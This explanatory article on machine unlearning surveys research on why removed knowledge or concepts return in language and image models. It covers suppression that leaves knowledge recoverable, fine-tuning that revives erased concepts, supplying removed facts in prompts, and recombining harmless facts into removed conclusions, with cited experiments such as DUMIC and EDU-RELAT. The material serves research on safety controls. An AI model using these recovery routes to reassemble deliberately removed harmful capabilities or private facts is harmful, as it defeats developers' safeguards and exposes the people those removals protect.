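# Reassembling removed harmful outputs from individually benign components

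## What it means to remove something from a model, and how it can come back

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data, facts or abilities. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and researchers asked what that right means for a model already trained on the data. Developers now also want models to unlearn copyrighted characters and dangerous expertise. In image generators, unlearning is usually called concept erasure, and its goal is to stop the model from drawing a named object, style or theme.

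Some unwanted outputs consist of harmless parts. A developer who removes such an output normally leaves the parts in place because they have other uses, so the model or its user may be able to reassemble the output. How serious this is depends on what unlearning does to a model, and unlearning does less than its name suggests.

### Why a model is not a database

A generative model is, in effect, a very large formula for producing text or images. It contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the formula predicts the training material well. One photograph of a dog slightly changes a great many parameters, and each parameter is shaped by countless photographs, so no photograph is stored in a place of its own. The model retains mostly patterns, and it is useful because it can combine them. A model trained on pictures of dogs and pictures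 of skateboards can draw a dog on a skateboard, even if its training data included no such picture.

An administrator can remove Susan's telephone number from a database by deleting its row, but a model has no such row. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the information a model observed in training from the latent information it can derive. In the paper's example, one training sentence places Carlos at a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another says Susan lives in Philadelphia. No sentence puts Carlos in Philadelphia on Thursday, so there is no record of that to delete, but a model may well produce that answer. The answer may also be wrong, since Carlos might have joined the party by video.

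Developers can design around this to some extent. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model built with a separate component, a "sink", for knowledge from one source. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, the model continued with characters and places from the series when the Harry Potter sink was on, and with coherent text about a city council meeting when it was off. Turning off a sink is much closer to deleting a record, but the developer has to plan for it before training, and most requests concern models that already exist.

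### What should go and what should stay

Every unlearning request involves a forget set, the material whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the material whose influence should stay. Let *A* be a training procedure, *D* the full dataset and *F* the forget set. The developer has the model *A*(*D*) and wants one that resembles *A*(*D* \ *F*), the model the same procedure would have produced without *F*.

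A standard test called TOFU illustrates the split. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a language model first learns 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The forget set covers ten of the authors and the retain set covers the other 190. The split is clean because the authors appear only in this dataset, so everyone can agree on which sentences contain facts about them.

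Real targets are seldom so tidy. The easiest is a data item, such as one document that gives Susan's number. The number is a fact, and it may also appear in a hundred other documents. "Spiderman" is a concept that the model has pieced together from films, toys, jokes and children's costumes. Mathematical reasoning is an ability, and nobody could list the examples that taught it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) describes how attribution gets harder along the same progression. A developer can point to a data item and can perhaps trace a fact through many documents, but can hardly say where an ability came from, because it arises when several more basic competences work together. A forget set is a natural way to specify a data item, but it becomes increasingly artificial for facts, concepts and abilities.

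### Removal, suppression and the "gold standard"

Bogen and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" now covers two different goals. Removal means that the chosen training data no longer influence the model's parameters. Suppression means that the model, or the product around it, becomes less likely to give a certain output. A developer can suppress an output by training the model further to avoid it, or by adding a filter that blocks it before it reaches the user. Most methods called unlearning in generative AI are suppression, and Bogen and colleagues remark that they resemble ordinary alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour, more than they resemble forgetting.

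The surest form of removal is to delete the forget set from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the "gold standard" because data that was never used in training cannot have shaped the parameters. But one training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, as Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) note in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, and the next deletion request would require another run. Cheaper exact methods organize training from the start so that only part of it has to be repeated, but they do not help with a model that was trained in the usual way.

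Retraining is mainly a standard for judging other methods. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) still treats the retrained model as the goal and ranks methods by their distance from it. A method can miss that goal by forgetting too much as well as too little. In a test on news articles, several methods reduced word-for-word recall below the retrained model's level and substantially damaged knowledge that was supposed to stay.

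The standard measures the training data's influence, but most people who ask for unlearning care about outputs. Bogen and colleagues give two examples. If a developer removes every trace of one telephone number from the training data and retrains, the new model still learns what telephone numbers look like and can produce that one. If the developer removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman, the model may still draw a figure close enough to raise a copyright claim, because fan photographs and Halloween costumes remain in the data. Removing comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form as well might well work, but it would wreck the model for other purposes, and there is no obvious place to stop between the two extremes.

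The image generator CommonCanvas comes close to a natural experiment. It was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, though it did include people's holiday photos from Disney World. When asked for Mickey Mouse, the model draws something a court might find substantially similar to him.

Language models show the same thing. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained without TOFU's forget set still gave a considerable share of that set's answers. The test probably makes some of them easy to guess. For example, one of the invented authors is called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and a model can guess from his name that he was born in Kuwait. Such guesses are still a form of generalisation, and real facts can often be guessed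 in the same way.

Bogen and colleagues identify five mismatches between what people hope unlearning will do and what its methods achieve. Two have already come up: suppressing an output does not remove the data from the model, and removing the data does not reliably suppress the output. The third is that a model is distinct from its outputs, which also depend on what the user types. If a model has trained on the records of many people similar to Susan, and a user enters Susan's age and address, the model may infer something about her health even though her own records have been removed. The fourth is that a model is distinct from the uses people make of it, since someone can use a harmless answer for a harmful purpose.

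The last mismatch is collateral damage. Diamant and colleagues wrote 100 safe biology questions, with the help of a language model, on topics close to a hazardous forget set. One open model answered all of them correctly before unlearning, but only 26 to 48 per cent afterwards, depending on which of five unlearning methods was used. Scores on a broad general-knowledge test fell much less, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed most of the harm.

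### Return because the knowledge was only hidden

A removed output can come back in four ways, and developers need to distinguish them because they call for different remedies. In the simplest case, the removal method suppressed the output but left the knowledge in the model.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes an experiment with two small language models, one trained on both retain and forget data and the other on retain data alone. The experimenters trained the first model to copy the second's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, so its outputs suggested perfect unlearning. But when they trained both models on the forget data, the first learned it significantly faster, because its parameters had kept something that comparing outputs had not revealed. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) likewise reports that a model can appear from its outputs to have forgotten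 information that is still recoverable from its internal representations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

The effect is not universal. *UNO* (2025) describes a similar relearning test on small image generators. On celebrity faces, every unlearned model recovered the forgotten attribute 1.3 to 1.5 times as readily as a retrained model. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models resisted relearning better than the retrained one. Resistance to relearning therefore depends a good deal on the data, so a result on one dataset is poor evidence about another.

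Knowledge that a model has supposedly forgotten can often be recovered without a clever attack. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that indirect and reversed questions brought out more of it than adversarial ones. Deliberate attacks worsen the problem, and Diamant and colleagues found that removal methods that look alike under direct questioning can differ widely under attempts to extract the knowledge.

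### Return through later training

Developers usually fine-tune a model, training it a little further on a small dataset to give it a new skill or style, and users of openly published models do the same. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues showed that even innocent fine-tuning can undo concept erasure, an effect they called concept resurgence.

The experimenters applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. One task was to erase 100 celebrities, and another was to erase cars, ships and birds. They then fine-tuned each resulting model on randomly chosen images of other celebrities or objects. The table gives the results for version 1.4 of the generator, as the percentage of test images in which an automatic classifier recognised the erased celebrity or object.

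| Erasure method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Objects, before fine-tuning | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

SalUn's results on objects don't show resurgence, because it had barely erased the objects to begin with. But EraseDiff went from almost zero to 99.5 per cent on objects. UCE hardly changed. It makes a single calculated edit that maps the erased name to a broader one, such as "a person", and Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that this direct mapping protects it. Resurgence was also milder for a single fictional character, Iron Man, who reappeared in at most 37 per cent of images. The "unrelated" fine-tuning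 images were not always entirely unrelated, since the models that had lost some celebrities were trained on other celebrities, but an engineer might still fine-tune a model that way without a second thought. In some cases a model drew the erased thing when asked for something else, such as a car when asked for an aeroplane.

To explain the effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified, linear image generator. Such generators learn to recover images from noise. Let *C* be the space of directions that belongs to the erased concept, and *S* the space of directions in which the fine-tuning data push the model. They prove that

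$$\|P_C(\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_t)\|_F \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(S,C)}$$

The left side is the strength of the push back into *C* at noise step *t*. On the right, *α*ₜ is the share of the original image that survives the noise at that step, and *γ* measures the overlap between *S* and *C*. If *γ* is above zero, fine-tuning must push the model some way back towards the erased concept, even if the data is harmless. But *γ* is a worst case over all directions in *S*, so a single fine-tuning direction that has no overlap with *C* reduces it to zero, and the inequality then guarantees nothing. The proof is therefore more useful for explaining how resurgence can happen than for showing that it is inevitable.

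Newer methods reduce the problem. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased the concept "gun" from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the model on four photographs of a dog. With ESD, the basic measure of how often guns still appeared rose from 2 to 24 per cent. They noticed that fine-tuning leaves certain attention heads (small units that relate parts of the input to one another) almost unchanged. Their own method avoids editing those heads, and with it the measure rose only from 0 to 6 per cent. When they let the method edit all the heads, the measure rose from 0 to 34 per cent. They concede that no comparable method, including their own, gives a general guarantee once someone trains the model on the erased concept itself.

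Fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can bring back what it was made to forget. Earlier work attributed this to data on related topics. Yoon and colleagues doubted this explanation and tested it on TOFU, where the model had to forget the full names of certain authors. They then fine-tuned the model on either other facts about the same authors or questions of the same form about different authors. The second set consistently brought back more of the forgotten names, so sentence form mattered more than subject. Under one unlearning method, the second set quickly brought names back at a stage where the first brought back none. TOFU's questions are unusually formulaic, which may exaggerate the effect, but the result still makes it hard to call a fine-tuning dataset safe merely because it never mentions the forgotten topic. Yoon and colleagues also found that rephrasing the forget set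 in many forms before unlearning it is a partial remedy.

### Return through the prompt

A user can also tell the model the information that was removed. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) named this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning*. It relies on in-context learning, the ability of language models to use information that appears only in the prompt.

Their example is a model with six basic notions: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. A developer forbids tigers and removes the concept perfectly. "Big" and "striped" have to stay because the model needs them for zebras, and "cat" was never forbidden. A user can then restore the concept by telling the model that a certain word means a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers as before.

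Better unlearning would not prevent this, because even a model that never trained on tigers, the best result any unlearning method could achieve, has the same weakness. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to regulate content will need to filter the model's inputs and outputs, though they expect those filters to be imperfect too. Their paper makes its argument without experiments, so it leaves open how much a real model would help. That surely depends on how much the model can correctly infer beyond what the user supplies, which could range from a page of inferences from a one-line definition to almost nothing.

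This kind of return is sometimes desirable. After a developer removes a person's medical details from a model, that person may paste them into a prompt and ask for help with a form. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) tested six unlearning methods on TOFU with the removed facts supplied in the prompt. All six damaged the model's ability to use those facts. On the smaller of two models, the loss ranged from 15.5 to 100 per cent, and some methods left the model producing gibberish. Adding a term to the training objective that rewards correct use of supplied facts raised the average score on that model from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1, with little change in forgetting. A developer has to decide the purpose of removal before choosing a method, because a model that can use removed information supplied in a prompt is useful when the purpose is privacy or copyright,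 but is a failure when the purpose is to prevent anyone from using an ability.

### Return by recombination

The remaining way a removed output can come back is recombination, in which it is produced from components that were left in place. In ununlearning the user brings back what was missing, but in recombination nothing is missing, because the developer permitted every component and removed only their combination. Barez and colleagues regard this as a basic limit on unlearning for safety, since harmful abilities can emerge from pieces of knowledge that are each harmless. Their argument is about how abilities arise, and how often this happens in practice is a separate, empirical question.

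Harmless components can be recombined in three places, the first of which is inside the model. Suppose a developer has removed the fact that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday but kept the facts about Carlos's party and Susan's address, both harmless. The model may combine them itself and answer a direct question about Carlos. In this case, the target lies in the deductive closure of the remaining facts, meaning everything that follows from them by given rules. Similarly, an image generator can draw a forbidden theme by combining permitted objects.

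The model can also join the pieces during a conversation. The user asks about the party, then about Susan's home, and a few turns later the model draws the conclusion from both answers, which are still in its context. Each reply is unobjectionable, so a filter that checks replies one at a time flags none of them.

A person can also combine the pieces. On Monday someone asks about the party, and on Wednesday about Susan's home, perhaps using two different models or a search engine, and works out the rest alone. Bogen and colleagues raise the hardest version, in which the user already has every piece but one and the model supplies the last, which is harmless by itself. The only change to the model's parameters that would prevent this is removing that harmless piece, and the developer can't know what else the user has collected.

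## Removing a fact that can be deduced from other facts

Recombination is easiest to study with facts, because logic specifies exactly when one fact follows from others. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses this to define what a developer has to remove so that a fact can no longer be deduced. In its example, about an invented family, a developer wants a language model to forget that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. The model also knows that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and that he is Wyatt's father. If the developer removes only the fact about Camila and Wyatt, anyone can ask the model for the other two facts and deduce the one that was removed.

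### Facts, rules and deductive closure

Wu and colleagues write each fact as a triple, which consists of a thing, a relation and another thing. Camila's motherhood becomes (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). All the facts the model holds make up its knowledge base, *K*. A rule turns some facts into another fact, and the one at work here is

$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

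In words, if X's husband is Z and Y's father is also Z, then Y is X's child. With Camila as X, Wyatt as Y and Xavier as Z, the rule recovers the fact the developer removed.

A person can go on applying rules, using each conclusion as a premise for the next, until nothing new comes out. The result is the deductive closure Ω(*K*, *R*), the smallest set of facts that contains *K* and to which the rules *R* add nothing. Now let *U* be the facts that an unlearning method actually removes. The method has deeply unlearned the target *k* if

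$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

If the method removes *k* but *k* is still in the closure of what remains, Wu and colleagues call the unlearning superficial.

In Camila's case, deep unlearning also requires removing at least one of the two premises, and even that may not be enough. If the developer removes the fact that Wyatt's father is Xavier, the model may still contain the facts that Wyatt has a sister and that her father is Xavier. Together with the rule that siblings share a father, these imply the removed premise, which combines with the other premise to imply the target. The developer has to trace every such chain of deductions back from the target.

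This is stricter than requiring the model to match one retrained without the fact, since the retrained model would still learn both premises from the rest of the data. The definition also applies whether or not the model can combine the premises, because a person could do so. Removing premises also affects people who didn't request any removal. For example, protecting Camila's privacy may require the model to forget who Wyatt's father is.

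### Choosing what else to remove

A developer could satisfy the definition by making the model forget the whole family. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues define a minimal deep unlearning set. Removing the whole set prevents the model from deducing the target, but removing only part of it does not. Camila's family has two such sets: the target plus the fact about her husband, and the target plus the fact about Wyatt's father.

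A minimal set is not always the smallest one. Suppose a target follows from A and B together, from A and C, and from A and D. Removing the target and A blocks all three deductions. Removing the target, B, C and D also blocks them, and this larger set is also minimal because putting back any one of its members would make the target deducible again. A developer can find a minimal set fairly easily by starting with any set that works and going through its facts one at a time, putting back each one that doesn't make the target deducible again. Finding the smallest set can mean comparing an enormous number of combinations, because removing one fact may block several deductions and the best choice for one deduction depends on the choices made for the others.

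Database researchers study a closely related problem called "resilience", which is to find the smallest number of records one must delete to make a query false. *New Results for the Complexity of Resilience for Binary Conjunctive Queries* (2019) gives examples of queries for which the problem is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in a reasonable time. The difficulty depends on the structure of the query, and *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (2015) describes other classes of queries for which a computer can solve the problem quickly. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and a developer with a small, tidy set of facts may never encounter one.

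Removing the smallest set of facts may also be the wrong goal. *Aggregated Deletion Propagation for Counting Conjunctive Query Answers* (2020) distinguishes deleting the fewest records from losing the fewest other answers. If a model uses one fact in hundreds of harmless inferences, removing three obscure facts may do less damage than removing that one.

### Recall and accuracy

Wu and colleagues score an unlearning method with two numbers. Let *M* be the collection of all minimal sets for the target, and let *U*\* be the one that the method came closest to removing completely. Then

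$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^* \in M} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|} \qquad\qquad \text{Accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}$$

Recall is the share of *U*\* that the method removed. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that survived.

For example, a knowledge base might contain ten facts: the target, its premises A and B, and seven unrelated facts. One minimal set is {target, A}. If a method removes only the target, recall is 1/2, and accuracy is 8/8 because all eight facts outside the set remain. If it removes the target, A and one unrelated fact, recall is 2/2 and accuracy is 7/8. Removing the target, A and B gives the same scores, because B does not need to be removed once A is gone.

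Anyone who reasons correctly can still deduce the target at a recall of 1/2, or even 0.8. The deductions fail only when the method has removed some minimal set completely, which means a recall of 1. Lower values measure progress towards deep unlearning.

Computing recall exactly can be NP-hard, so Wu and colleagues approximate it. Their program removes a randomly chosen premise from each way of deducing the target, does the same for every premise it removes, and then restores any facts it did not need to remove. Running this repeatedly produces different minimal sets, between 6 and 17 of them for more than half of the facts in their dataset. If the program misses some minimal sets, it may underestimate recall but cannot overestimate it.

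### The family experiment of 2024

To test existing methods, Wu and colleagues first looked at real knowledge bases but found them too incomplete. Some recorded that country A borders country B but not that B borders A. So they built EDU-RELAT, a synthetic dataset that describes 100 fictitious people across four generations. It has 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules for deducing one family relationship from others.

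They fine-tuned four language models until each had memorised the dataset, then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time, with four unlearning methods:

- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so that the model gets worse at predicting the target.
- Negative preference optimization also makes the target less likely, but limits how far the model can drift from the original.
- Task vector trains a copy of the model too hard on the target and subtracts the resulting change from the original.
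- Who's Harry Potter uses a similar overtrained copy to decide which words to make less likely.

Each method has a setting for how strongly it unlearns. The table shows the accuracy that remained once the setting was high enough for a recall of at least 0.8, averaged over the 55 facts.

| Model | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimization | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
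| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. The best result, 0.77, means losing roughly 160 of the other 700 or so facts without fully forgetting the target. Gradient ascent could suppress the target alone with little damage, so removing the premises caused most of the loss. Deeply unlearning one fact in this dataset can require removing more than ten facts. Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept over 80 per cent of the biographical facts but only about 60 per cent of the family relationships.

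The models are small and old by now, but a more important limit is that the methods received only the target fact as training material. They had no list of rules or premises, so any removal of a premise was a useful side effect. The experiment shows that ordinary unlearning does not find the premises by itself, but it provides little evidence about what a method could do if it were given them.

Larger models did somewhat better, and Wu and colleagues suspect that these models better represent the connections between facts. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that unlearning also works better when the model originally learned the facts from several paraphrases, and that it is hard to unlearn a single fact from a longer passage.

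### When the model does the deducing

The family experiment counts the premises a model keeps, without testing whether the model can reason from them. Newer tests check whether the model can state the conclusion. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) uses real facts from Wikidata, a public database of general knowledge, and scores direct, reversed and multi-step questions separately. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the model's answer shares fewer words with the correct one. After negative preference optimization, Llama-3-8B scored 0.635 on direct questions, 0.406 on multi-step questions and 0.209 on reversed ones.

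Mistral-7B looked much better under the same method, scoring 0.992 on direct questions and 0.998 on multi-step ones. But it had scored 0.582 on the multi-step questions before unlearning, so it was already getting many of them wrong. Dahal and colleagues also propose their own method, which trains the model to preserve facts near the target while suppressing the target itself. It scored at least 0.999 on direct and multi-step questions with both models, but 0.725 and 0.562 on reversed ones.

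Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, approach the problem from the other end. In their test the forgotten fact is a step on the way to the answer. For example, a model that should have forgotten that Louis Joseph was a French citizen has to say on which continent he held citizenship. They wrote questions in six logical forms:

- chaining one fact to the next
- applying a general rule to a particular case
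- carrying a property over from one name to another name for the same thing
- finding what satisfies several conditions at once
- eliminating the alternatives
- reasoning backwards from a consequence that did not happen

Forgetting varied widely across the forms of question. On Llama-3.1-8B, the task vector method reduced accuracy by 63.5 per cent on chained questions but by only 27.6 per cent on backward ones. A newer method, PALU, reduced it by 11.3 per cent on chained questions and 78.6 per cent on elimination questions. Because methods differ in which questions they handle poorly, a developer cannot test one form and assume the result holds for the others.

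A correct answer in such a test is only indirect evidence that the fact survived, because a model might guess "Europe" from Louis Joseph's name. The test itself may also supply the knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model, which undermines the common claim that unlearning is shallow. For example, a question that mentions Camila's husband gives the model one of the two premises needed for the deduction.

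### Weighing facts by the model's confidence

The discussion so far treats a fact as either present in a model or absent from it, but models hold some facts more firmly than others, and many real inferences are only probable. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents an evaluation that allows for both.

They took 200 target facts per model from YAGO3-10, a collection of over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. For each target they looked for chains of up to three facts that lead from its subject to its object. They asked the unlearned model whether each candidate fact was true, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the possible answers, and measured its uncertainty by the entropy of the three probabilities:

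$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it splits evenly between two answers. A model that puts 90 per cent on "Yes" and 10 per cent on "No" has an entropy of about 0.47. Wei and colleagues kept a fact if "Yes" was the most likely answer and the entropy was at most 1, which is a generous test. They gave the kept facts and their entropies to a second AI model, which rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the facts supported the target. The effectiveness score is the relative fall in that rating, so a drop from 5 to 4 gives 0.2.

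Unlearning looked less effective when the judge had the supporting facts as well as the target. Effectiveness was at least 20 per cent lower for most combinations of model and method, and over 30 per cent lower for more than half. With one method on Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.715 to 0.516. Methods that left neighbouring facts intact also tended to leave the supporting facts intact, the same trade-off as in the family experiment.

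Some of these inferences are rather loose. One model had apparently lost the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The judge inferred it from two facts the model retained, that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. The conclusion is a decent guess, but an architect can be known for its work with a company without having worked on a particular building.

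Wei and colleagues checked the judge against three doctoral students on 50 targets, and the ratings agreed well overall. In one disagreement, the target was the fact that Mooresville, North Carolina, is in Iredell County. The human rating was 4, based on a chain that placed Mooresville in Mecklenburg County, Mecklenburg County in Pineville, and Pineville in Iredell County. The conclusion is true, but the chain puts a county inside a town. It still counted as a leak because judges were instructed to treat all of the model's beliefs as true. A real user couldn't distinguish this chain from an equally bad one with a false conclusion.

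Wei and colleagues also found that unlearning looked more effective when they ignored facts the model held with low confidence, and they conclude that weak associations can reveal a removed fact. That seems right, although the result follows partly from the design, since including more facts adds ways to deduce the target. This kind of evaluation probably overstates what a cautious person could learn from a model. But it can also miss some deductions, because it is limited by the judge's ability to find them and by the database that supplied the candidates.

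### Cutting the paths to a fact

If ordinary methods do not find the premises, a developer can look for them first and then unlearn them. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a procedure called DUMIC. In its Harry Potter example, a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer it from the fact that Arthur and Molly are the parents of both.

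DUMIC begins by asking the model for facts about Ron, then for facts about whatever those answers mention, and so on up to a fixed number of steps. It records each chain that reaches Ginny. The model's answers may be incomplete, so DUMIC also uses a technique called the Jacobian lens to read more names from the model's intermediate representations. A language model then checks whether each chain supports the target, and DUMIC discards chains containing facts in which the original model's confidence is too low. The remaining chains form a network of names joined by facts.

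The last step is a minimum cut, a standard calculation that separates two points in a network by removing links with the smallest possible total weight. DUMIC weights each link by the model's confidence in that fact, so it tends to remove facts in which the model has low confidence. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.6 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.9 that Arthur is Ginny's father, 0.9 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that Molly is Ginny's mother. Two paths connect Ron to Ginny, one through each parent. The minimum cut removes Arthur's link to Ron and Molly's link to Ginny, with a total weight of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3.

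Suppose the model also contains the fact that Arthur and Molly are married, but the search missed it. After the cut, the model still contains the facts that Molly is Ron's mother, that she is married to Arthur, and that Arthur is Ginny's father. Together, these imply again that Ron and Ginny are siblings. If the search had found the marriage, with a confidence of 0.8, the minimum cut would have removed the facts about who both of Ron's parents are, with a total weight of 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. The calculation was correct both times, but the first cut failed because a cut can only block paths in the network that the search found.

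Computers find minimum cuts quickly, so DUMIC avoids the hard search for the smallest set, but it considers only premises that form a chain from one name to the other. An inference by elimination, for example, may not form such a chain. Confidence is also a crude basis for choosing which facts to remove, since a model may have low confidence in an important fact and high confidence in a trivial one.

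Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on relations from the seven Harry Potter novels, using Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. As targets for each model, they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths. They then compared unlearning the targets alone, the targets plus the facts DUMIC selected, and the targets plus every supporting fact the search had found. For Qwen, these sets contained 100, 236 and 616 training examples, so DUMIC added about 1.4 facts per target.

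The first number in each table cell is the forgetting score. A path scores 1 if the model now gets any of the path's facts wrong, and otherwise scores the relative fall in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact. The second number is the share of nearby, unrelated facts for which the model's answer stayed the same. "With retain set" means the method also trained on facts to keep, and SimNPO is a simplified form of negative preference optimization.

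| Model and method | Targets alone | Targets and DUMIC's selection | Targets and all supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.926 / 0.745 | 0.963 / 0.707 |
| Qwen, negative preference | 0.794 / 0.889 | 0.926 / 0.777 | 0.965 / 0.647 |
| Qwen, SimNPO | 0.806 / 0.854 | 0.905 / 0.780 | 0.946 / 0.652 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent with retain set | 0.839 / 0.873 | 0.936 / 0.781 | 0.937 / 0.742 |
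| Qwen, negative preference with retain set | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.883 / 0.891 | 0.947 / 0.613 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 0.690 / 0.905 | 1.000 / 0.000 |
| Gemma, negative preference | 0.568 / 0.897 | 0.700 / 0.900 | 1.000 / 0.000 |
| Gemma, SimNPO | 0.419 / 0.898 | 0.687 / 0.905 | 0.809 / 0.790 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent with retain set | 0.107 / 0.976 | 0.491 / 0.948 | 0.208 / 0.940 |
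| Gemma, negative preference with retain set | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.583 / 0.844 | 0.999 / 0.196 |

DUMIC's selection improved forgetting in every row. On Qwen it usually harmed nearby facts noticeably, while on Gemma the harm was mostly small. Two of the perfect scores in the last column are worthless because Gemma forgot everything only after the unlearning had wrecked it, and its score on a separate reasoning test also fell to zero. Testing nearby facts can also miss damage. With gradient ascent and a retain set, DUMIC left 95 per cent of Gemma's nearby answers unchanged, but Gemma's reasoning score dropped from 0.814 to 0.590.

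Some of the improvement came from more training. When Wang and colleagues enlarged Qwen's target-only set to the same size, 236 examples, gradient ascent's score rose from 0.799 to 0.871, more than half the way to DUMIC's 0.926. Choosing the right facts still helped with all five methods, by between 0.033 and 0.167, but it also removed some nearby knowledge each time.

The forgetting score averages over paths, but deep unlearning requires breaking every path. If a target has twenty paths and the method breaks nineteen, the score is 0.95 and the target can still be deduced. So even Qwen's best results do not show that the model has deeply unlearned most of its targets.

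The search was also incomplete. It found at least one valid path for 96 per cent of the targets on Qwen and 93 per cent on Gemma, compared with 91 and 76 per cent without the Jacobian lens. But finding every path is much harder than finding one. On Gemma the search kept 1,376 paths, while a search of the reference network that Wang and colleagues had built from the novels kept 2,794. Forgetting also fell as the list of targets grew. Averaged over the five methods on Qwen, it was 0.99 with 50 targets, 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have covered the additional targets less well.

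### Where the exact account stops

Someone could list every fact and rule about the invented family, but nobody has a complete list of either outside such a dataset. Even short lists of rules contain mistakes: the rule about husbands and fathers fails for stepmothers, and two of the ten rules that Wu and colleagues print for "child" would count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child. Dahal and colleagues acknowledge that their test, which uses real facts, leaves out many kinds of dependency, including reasoning across subjects.

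Some rules are only probably true. For example, Wei and colleagues note that a professional athlete usually lives where the team is based. A developer who wants to hide an athlete's home town might have to remove the athlete's team, or the team's location, which every sports fan knows. Almost any fact is weak evidence for many others, so the set of facts to remove keeps growing unless somebody decides how much evidence is too much. Wei and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both include such a threshold in their definitions, but its value can't be derived from logic. For combinations of image concepts, there isn't even an agreed way to write down the rules.

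The definition also covers only the facts stored in the model, although which premise the developer should remove depends on what users already know. In Camila's family, the definition rates removing her marriage and removing the name of Wyatt's father as equally good choices. If the local newspaper reported the marriage, however, only removing the father's name would help prevent the deduction.

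## Removing an image theme made of permitted concepts

An image generator that can draw children, wine and people drinking can also draw a child drinking wine. A developer who wants to prevent only pictures of underage drinking can't erase any one of these concepts without also losing harmless images, such as children in storybooks or wine on restaurant menus. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* to introduce a task they call concept combination erasing.

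### Defining the task

Nie and colleagues count objects, attributes and styles as visual concepts. A combination *m* joins several of them:

$$m = c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge c_k$$

A theme *d* is a label that covers many combinations of concepts. "Underage drinking", for example, covers kids who drink wine and boys who drink beer. The developer has to change the model's parameters so that it is much less likely to produce images of theme *d*, while its ability to produce images of other themes stays nearly the same.

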